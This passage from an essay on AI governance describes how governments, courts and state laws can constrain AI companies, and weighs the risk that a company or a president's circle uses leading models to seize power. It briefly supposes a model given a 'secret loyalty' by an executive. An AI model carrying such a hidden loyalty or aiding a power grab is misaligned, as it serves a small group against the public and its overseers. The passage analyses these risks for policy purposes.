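A state can control AI companies more directly. They need land, electricity, imported chips and permission to operate, and none of them has an army. In 2026 the American government temporarily blocked two new models and gave itself early access to later ones. Officials could also cut off a data centre's power or send the police. These powers would work better against a company that openly defied the law than against one that the government depended on or had not yet noticed.

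Courts and state officials have already changed some decisions by companies and the government. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped a plan to free its business from its non-profit parent's control, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Anthropic challenged Hegseth's sanctions in court, and in March 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked one of them. Such cases take at least weeks, so they help little against a coup that succeeds in days.

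New state laws mainly give governments more information. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. Developers must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. This matters because a small group would probably use a model that outsiders had never seen. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting time to 72 hours. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, a small amount for a company like Anthropic, which earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter.

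Both laws focus on accidents and misuse that could cause mass casualties or enormous damage. California's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. An executive who used a model to gain political influence, or who gave it a secret loyalty that had not yet done any harm, might not have to report it under either law.

Stronger government control would make it harder for a company to seize power but could make it easier for officials to do so. If a president can decide who gets the best models and punish companies that refuse certain uses, the president's circle could become the small group that holds the lead. Anthropic restrained the government when it refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance, and so did the judge who blocked one of the sanctions against the company. It is much harder for a small group to take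 over a country in which companies, officials and courts can each refuse the others.
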